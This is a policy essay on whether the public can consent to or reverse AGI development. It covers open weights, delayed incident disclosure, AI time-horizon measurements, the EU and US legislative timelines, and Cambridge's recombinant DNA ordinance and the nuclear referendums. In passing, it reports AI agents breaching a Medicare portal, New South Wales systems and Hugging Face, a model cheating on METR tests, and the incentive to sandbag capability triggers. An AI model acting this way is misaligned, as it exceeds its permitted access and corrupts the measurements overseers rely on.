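Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data through its chatbot, which had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But the order could not affect the copies of the weights that people had downloaded.

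Carvalho gives a good reason to welcome open releases. If AGI is cheap enough for small organisations to run, the leading companies can't coerce anyone by threatening to cut off access, and every country could have its own system. He thought this had become much more likely after R1. An open release can therefore weaken the laboratories' power over the public, but it also leaves the public unable to refuse the technology.

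R1's published weights could not be withdrawn, but this mattered little because newer models soon overtook it. A public that regretted the release could wait for people to lose interest. Waiting would not help with a model that was dangerous however capable other models became, since better models wouldn't make the old copies safer. If somebody published the weights of an AGI, no later vote could withdraw them.

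### Knowledge kept inside the company

People can't object to something they don't know about. Besides using models internally before release, laboratories decide when to tell outsiders what went wrong. In 2026, Australia learned how long that can take. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own, accessed non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, on a model it had not released. The sequence below comes mostly from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

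- 18 June (already 19 June in Australia): The agent accesses the files.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff see the email during a daily check.
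- 15 September: They confirm the weakness, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month, while at the UN General Assembly in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell the government. For up to 55 of those days, apparently nobody at the company had noticed what its agent had done. The company then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email.

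On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, but the Medicare case was apparently not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* points out that the company's reporting framework puts cases involving third parties on a slower track. The government wasn't in a hurry to publish either. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would announce anything without the other's consent.

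OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and officials rated the breach's impact as low. But if a company takes 29 days to report an apparently minor incident to a friendly government, it may take longer to reveal an advance in AI research that would help its competitors.

The effects of late disclosure are only partly reversible. Services Australia could still close the portal in September, but it had lost the chance to act in June. The affair led the government to announce plans for an AI safety regulator on 10 November, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, but this is still a promise. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18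 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the accepted recommendations call for officials to consider reporting requirements but set no rule or start date, and Australia doesn't expect to introduce legislation until 2027.

### Inevitability and the race with China

If people believe that AGI will arrive whatever they do, they have little reason to demand a vote on it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, examines how laboratory leaders convey this belief. It closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines what a text includes and omits and how its wording supports the writer's authority. Altman and Amodei ran rival companies with different attitudes to risk, so anything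 their essays shared was less likely to reflect one man's personality.

Barkett found four moves in both essays. First, the writers distance themselves from grand prophecy but then make grand predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Second, they present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and sums up decades of disputed research and expensive bets in three words, "deep learning worked". Third, they admit risks but don't change their forecasts because of them. Fourth, they make their companies seem indispensable while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors. Neither essay presents a slower path, or one under different control, as an option, so neither writer has to argue against it.

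This is a plausible reading of two texts, though Barkett acknowledges that it can't show whether readers were persuaded. The method could also support the same conclusion whatever a writer does, since ignoring risks looks evasive and discussing them supposedly absorbs the criticism. Barkett responds by asking whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. By that test, Amodei deserves some credit, because he discusses at length what would slow a powerful AI down, such as the time experiments take. Barkett grants that this is real analysis but thinks it mainly makes the optimistic numbers look calculated.

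Both men have since undercut the idea that nobody can control the pace of development. In autumn 2026 they called for limits on that pace, and Amodei postponed a training run. But neither has proposed not building AGI.

The race with China makes the claim that AGI is inevitable sound like a national security argument. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a conference in Sydney in October 2025 that innovation always comes before regulation and that the United States and China were competing over whether democratic or authoritarian values would shape AI. Australia was then debating its copyright law, and he said OpenAI would be there one way or another, according to Večernji list's *OpenAI odbio popustiti Australiji u sporu o autorskim pravima*, which relayed a Guardian report. The AI Now Institute argues that the belief that someone else will build AGI gives governments an excuse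 to do nothing. It adds that warnings of existential risk can have the same effect, because they make the technology look too powerful to leave to a rival.

DeepSeek showed that the competition is real, and it is a serious argument against stopping alone. But voters can weigh that argument, as they can the case for a larger army. Talk of inevitability is the easiest of these obstacles to reverse, because people need only change their minds. Laws and contracts that governments adopt because they believe such talk are harder to undo.

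### A public without bargaining power

Carvalho is most worried about what happens when elites no longer need other people's labour. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power with the rest of the population partly because they feared strikes and riots, which stopped production, and because factories needed healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative workers. If AI and robots did the work, a general strike would cost the owners little, and they would lose their material interest in everyone else's schools and hospitals.

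Carvalho thinks taxes could dwindle too. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and what it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its house, it would buy and sell hardly anything, so there would be very little to tax. It would also no longer depend on other people, whereas even a feudal lord needed his peasants, his steward and his blacksmith. Carvalho argues that this loss of mutual dependence could happen even if AGI were cheap and no company dominated the market.

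Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome, and no country has yet experienced it. The history he relies on shows people gaining rights when their labour was valuable, which is only indirect evidence that they would lose those rights if it became worthless. Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, but their votes protect them, and Carvalho himself treats ending Social Security as politically unthinkable.

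He could reply that votes only protect people while the powerful respect elections, and that AI would give the powerful fewer reasons to do so. Oil states are a rough comparison, since their rulers can get their income from oil instead of from workers. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the public's loss of economic leverage if they exist beforehand. If those institutions failed, the public might be unable to reverse anything else, because it would have no way to make anyone listen.

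People may also be slow to anticipate how AI will affect them. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job.

### ChatGPT since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the board learned of the release from Twitter. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, so it already had a much stronger model while the public was getting to know ChatGPT. It released GPT-4 the following March.

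Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google hurried out its own chatbot. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, at the White House. By September 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people. Any government that wanted to ban ChatGPT now would face far more opposition than in December 2022.

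Much of this can still be changed, however. OpenAI has kept the weights of ChatGPT's main models to itself, so it could still switch the service off everywhere. Most users still have jobs and can go on strike. A public that wants to keep ChatGPT could allow today's models but forbid the training of much more capable ones. But subscriptions to the current product help pay for its successors, which the companies have promised their investors.

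### The comparison with Uber

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by law professors Pollman and Barry (2017), describes how firms that make changing the law part of their business plan operate in legal grey areas, grow "too big to ban" and then mobilise their users for political support. Uber is the classic example. It expanded in defiance of local transport rules and, as Pollman and Barry explain, used its popularity with riders and drivers to pressure politicians into changing the law.

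This strategy first failed in Austin, Texas, where voters rejected looser rules for ride-hailing in May 2016, although Uber and Lyft heavily outspent their opponents. Both companies left the city. A year later, the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules, and the companies returned.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends some of this behaviour because it creates overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. The Austin vote partly supports this argument, since people had already taken the rides and knew what they were voting on. A taxi commission deciding in advance might have protected the taxi drivers. For most new services, letting people try them first and regulate them afterwards is a reasonable way around Collingridge's dilemma. But this approach, like Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, assumes that people will still be able to fix whatever goes wrong.

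Uber had to get around taxi laws, but no law required the laboratories to have a licence to train a large language model, so they mostly need legislators not to pass new restrictions. The closest parallel to the taxi laws is copyright. AI companies built their products on other people's writing, music and art, and Anthropic has lobbied Australia to reform its copyright law, according to The Standard. The head of Australia's recording industry association objected to "re-writing our laws to suit foreign commercial interests".

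### Reversals

Governments can phase out a technology even after it has attracted mass use and heavy investment. By the 1970s, people around the world relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had largely stopped making them by 1996, and the remaining countries followed by 2010.

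That success had unusual advantages. Only a few companies made most of the gas, scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers found substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Rich countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. AGI development is also concentrated in a few companies, and specialised AI might substitute for AGI in some uses, such as developing new medicines. But nobody can measure an AGI disaster before it happens. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, a long time when laboratories release new models every few months. Even after the treaty, the gas already in the atmosphere stayed there for decades, much as published model weights stay on people's hard drives.

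Italy's data protection authority acted faster. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The regulator had used existing privacy law to make a popular service change its terms within a month. But its task was to enforce that law, so it never asked Italians whether they wanted more powerful successors to ChatGPT, and OpenAI could keep developing them in California.

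### Does anyone have to intend it?

Regulatory entrepreneurs, by definition, intend to change the law. Lehane comes close to endorsing the order of events Uber followed when he claims that innovation always precedes regulation. Publishing weights is also deliberate, although a company may do it for the sake of openness or to win customers.

The rest can happen without anyone planning to pre-empt the public, because a company wants users and investors want a return. Barkett says the contradictions in Amodei's essay are not evidence of bad faith and attributes the rhetoric largely to the position both companies are in. Carvalho calls his scenario "not a conspiracy" and expects power to accumulate mostly through short-sighted steps. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry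 that staff had treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon had an obvious interest in giving that explanation, but an email to a security inbox fits it fairly well.

If ordinary incentives and procedures are enough to make laboratories act before the public can respond, even public-spirited executives will do so unless something makes them stop and tell people. After the Medicare affair, OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during training and decided to notify affected parties even before it fully understood what had happened. When another of its agents hacked a system in New South Wales, the company told the state government within 48 hours.

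## How far does lawmaking lag behind AI progress?

The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, but Australia doesn't expect to introduce legislation until 2027. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. To measure it, we need to know how long lawmaking takes and how much AI improves in the meantime. The dates of laws are easy to look up, but researchers disagree about how fast AI is improving.

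### The time horizon

The best-known yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

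p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do two days of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. The people METR times know as little about each project as a new employee would, so experienced staff would often be quicker.

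GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. METR revised its method between the two figures. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, a small change compared with the 270-fold increase. The choice of tasks can matter more. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

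METR could give only a minimum for Mythos because it was running out of hard tasks. Just five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable. Shorter horizons can be very uncertain too. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it exploited bugs in the tests. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

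*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse when the work required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

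### How much changes during a delay

If horizons double every d months, then during a delay of T months they grow by a factor of

2^(T/d).

In its first paper, METR estimated d at about seven months for the years since 2019. More recent estimates are close to four months. The table shows how much the choice of d matters.

| Process | Length | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
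| Citizens' assembly | 9 months | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| One term of the US Congress | 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Statute that takes five years | 5 years | 32,768-fold | 380-fold |

These figures extrapolate a past trend, which may not continue. Applying the largest one to a 16-hour horizon gives a task that would take one person about 260 years of full-time work. Nobody could test a model on such a task, and the number would probably be meaningless.

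Equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that AI models could get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

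A bigger dispute is whether any of this describes real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that it doesn't. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, models can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. If the projections were wrong only about the current level and right about the growth rate, legislators would have less than two years of extra time, since a 41-fold gap closes in between five and six doublings. But Naam also finds that horizons on real work, though still growing, are growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

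AI progress could also speed up. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

Even at the slower doubling time, a citizens' assembly could hear evidence about one generation of models and publish its recommendations after the next had arrived. This happens only if laboratories keep training while the assembly meets. If laboratories had to wait for its recommendations, the nine-month delay would still be a drawback for them and for anyone hoping for a cure, but the assembly's evidence would stay current.

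### The EU AI Act, date by date

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable can be set against the measured horizons.

| Date | AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
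| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 (3 hours 34 minutes) |
| March 2026 | | METR evaluates Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | |

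The EU's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. Slow lawmaking therefore has some advantages, since a faster EU might have passed a law in 2022 without them.

Even so, more than two and a half years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first duties on such models. The Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by fining developers or requiring them to withdraw a model. By then, the horizon had grown from minutes to more than a working day.

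The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied. The EU took more than three years to bring the Act into force and eight months to delay part of it. An amendment is simpler than a new law, but the comparison suggests that the EU can legislate faster when enough governments want it to.

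### State laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its reporting deadline is 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, starting in 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028.

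The federal government has spent a year trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to go further and said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted.

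None of these steps is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore had the same legal standing in early December 2026 as before. Congress could change that. The Senate had rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026), but the idea returned in June in a bipartisan draft that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If the doubling time is four months, three years means 512-fold growth. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft,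 is now rewriting its successor, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Federal pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it, and its main duties never took effect. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced it with a milder law based largely on giving notice. The state's politicians had their own doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

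### Is the law simply slow?

Legislatures can pass laws within days. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law in one day that let the government keep a steelworks running when its owner was considering closing the furnaces. In July 2014, it took four days to pass a law letting ministers order phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. A year later, the High Court ruled that parts of the 2014 law were incompatible with EU law, which shows the risk of passing a bill before members have time to read it properly.

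Some of the delay in AI law was a choice. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois's audits start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. He may have been right about the bill, but a faster legislature wouldn't have prevented the veto. Exactly one year later, he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

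Congress has also had time to act. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release and five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some members fear that rules would hurt innovation or help China, while others want strict rules and oppose a weak federal law that would displace state ones. Quicker procedures would not settle these disagreements about what to do.

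Legislators also lack information, and even a willing one can't regulate a capability that nobody outside the company has measured. METR doesn't have enough staff to test every model, and it publishes horizons only for models that are already public. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had completed three training runs between July and October 2026 that produced models it hadn't released. METR saw evidence about them, but its report was heavily redacted, and Naam says that Anthropic insisted on removing the most compelling parts. METR (2026) also discloses that its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Legislators who rely on published measurements may therefore be several months behind before they start drafting. OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement.

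### Shortening the lag

A legislature can save time by setting a goal in a statute and delegating the details, including later updates, to an agency. The EU's AI Act does this for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law, although Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object. California's SB 53 delegates less. A state department can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

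Delegating decisions to an agency weakens democratic control, because voters can't remove an official as they can a legislator. It has also become legally riskier in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would have to spell out in advance that an agency may, for example, halt a training run.

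Automatic triggers take effect without waiting for an official to decide. When a model crosses the EU's threshold for training computation, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and takes on extra duties. Training computation is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to danger. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, so such a trigger would not have detected it.

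A trigger based on capability would be closer to what people worry about, but it would depend on disputed tests. If a law had required a public review of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well under the limit or far over it, depending on how evaluators treated its cheating. Developers would also have a reason to make their models score badly. The law could reduce both problems by using several tests and counting an inconclusive result as over the limit, although review would then delay some harmless models.

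Sunset clauses keep outdated laws from lingering by making a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. Britain's rushed surveillance law of 2014 expired at the end of 2016, and Parliament had to debate a replacement. The audits and the freeze on state laws in the American draft of June 2026 would also have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

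A sunset clause in a ban on training AGI is dangerous because, if the legislature deadlocked, the ban would expire and laboratories could resume training without anyone having voted to let them. Without an expiry date, a small group of legislators could keep the ban going by blocking every vote. A legislature could instead set a date by which it must hold a vote and keep the ban in force until then.

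## What happened when earlier technologies were put to the public?

People argued about who may approve a risky technology long before anyone tried to build AGI. In June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment Berg was preparing with genes from a monkey virus. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack worried that its genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) says Pollack reportedly told his students that nobody should do the first, messiest experiments in secret and then present everyone else with a fait accompli at a press conference.

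Forty-seven years later, a Chinese scientist did roughly what Pollack had warned against. In between, cities and governments asked the public about several disputed technologies, and some of the answers lasted much longer than others.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk. In an interview published by the DNA Learning Center as *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg later stressed that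 they had never asked for all the work to stop. Many scientists still protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the conclusion that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs.

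Asilomar became famous as a success of scientific self-government, and *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how people still hold it up as a model. The scientists deserve credit for delaying their own research. But the people who would benefit from the experiments also judged the risks. They had largely settled that they would go ahead, and mostly discussed how to do so safely. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

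The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, where staff followed ordinary good practice, to P4, which had airlocks and showers. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air would leak in rather than out. Riskier work also called for weakened bacteria. At level EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but companies that took no grants could ignore them, and Congress never passed a law to cover those companies.

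Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section, described the project as a renovation and didn't mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned about the plan from a cover story in another paper and called hearings. When a biochemist assured him that the work was safe, Vellucci recalled finding millions of dead fish in the river one morning as a child.

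After the second hearing, in July 1976, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, but Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant work. On either account, scientists couldn't start the disputed experiments while the city was deciding.

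The council also set up a review board. In City of Cambridge (1976), a letter to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked its members. He chose residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. He decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he believed few who knew the subject had an open mind. The board was to find out whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for their safety committees' reports.

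The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. In January 1977, it recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH's. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Vellucci still wanted a ban, but after losing he voted for the board's version, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

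The Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February. It prohibited the most hazardous experiments, those that needed stricter containment than P3 laboratories and EK2 bacteria provided. For the rest, institutions had to train their staff, check laboratory workers' intestines for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member approved by a city board. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

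This case comes closest to collective consent of all those discussed here. The residents were well informed, the council acted before the work began, and the universities would have been bound by the decision whether it refused or permitted the work. But Sullivan had hand-picked the board, and its narrow task left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. Cambridge therefore consented to a type of laboratory without deciding whether people should redesign living things.

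Cambridge's rules nearly disappeared within three years. The council accidentally repealed them in 1978 while passing another ordinance, and by 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to function. Scheffler found that a company, Biogen, helped to revive the rules. It wanted to open a laboratory near MIT and Harvard, and it preferred strict rules that it knew to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question its scientists, the city wouldn't issue a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge.

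In return for its help, Biogen wanted no annual public review of its permit, because a review would have let the city pull "the rug" from under an expensive plant. The revised ordinance of 1981 replaced the review with an annual inspection, which made consent harder to revoke once a company had invested.

The dangers proved minimal, as many scientists had expected. The rules therefore delayed some useful work for little gain in safety, and the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments the NIH allowed. But the rules didn't drive the industry away. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the country's strictest biosafety ordinance created a surprisingly good environment for business. The nearby universities would have attracted companies anyway, so it is hard to say how much the ordinance contributed. The 1993 version of the ordinance,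 reprinted in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), keeps the NIH guidelines in force locally even if the NIH abolishes them.

### Two votes on nuclear power

Austria asked its voters much later in a project, when the nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, was ready to start. The main parties had agreed on nuclear power in the 1960s with hardly any argument. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how the government began an information campaign in 1976, but almost nobody except opponents came to its events, and they used them to recruit. By 1978, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, could no longer get the conservative opposition to share responsibility for opening the plant, so he turned to a referendum, which he had previously rejected.

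On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether parliament's decision on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should become law. The question, reproduced in Zeinhofer's *Volksabstimmungen*, named the start-up of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in brackets. The no side won with 50.47% of the vote, a margin of about 30,000 votes, on a turnout of 64%. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls it the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy. Because the vote concerned a specific law, the result took legal effect immediately. In December, parliament also banned nuclear power, and Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* notes that nobody could build another plant without first consulting the citizens.

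Some Austrians may have been voting against Kreisky rather than the plant. The House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978* recounts that he had hinted he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who had no objection to reactors a reason to vote no. The result was so narrow that their votes could have decided it. There is some evidence against this, though. Kreisky stayed, and his party won the next year's election with an even larger majority. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, cites a 1980 poll of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still didn't want the plant.

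The referendum kept Zwentendorf shut but did not end the argument. Kreisky and his successors kept looking for ways to open the plant. The owners agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985, by which time the plant had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), according to *After the Referendum*, a page on the plant's website. Bayer argues that the dispute ended only with the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, eight years after the vote, and that the political parties did more than the protesters or the voters to make opposition to nuclear power part of the national identity.

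Sweden voted on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It already had six working reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and six more were finished or under construction. Voters could choose between three options:

- Line 1, which the conservative Moderates backed, would phase out nuclear power at a pace that protected jobs and welfare, after using up to twelve reactors. It got 18.9%.
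- Line 2, from the Social Democrats and Liberals, had the same text on the front of the ballot paper. The back added energy saving and public ownership of major power stations. It got 39.1%.
- Line 3, from the Centre Party and the Communists, would stop the expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years. It got 38.7%.

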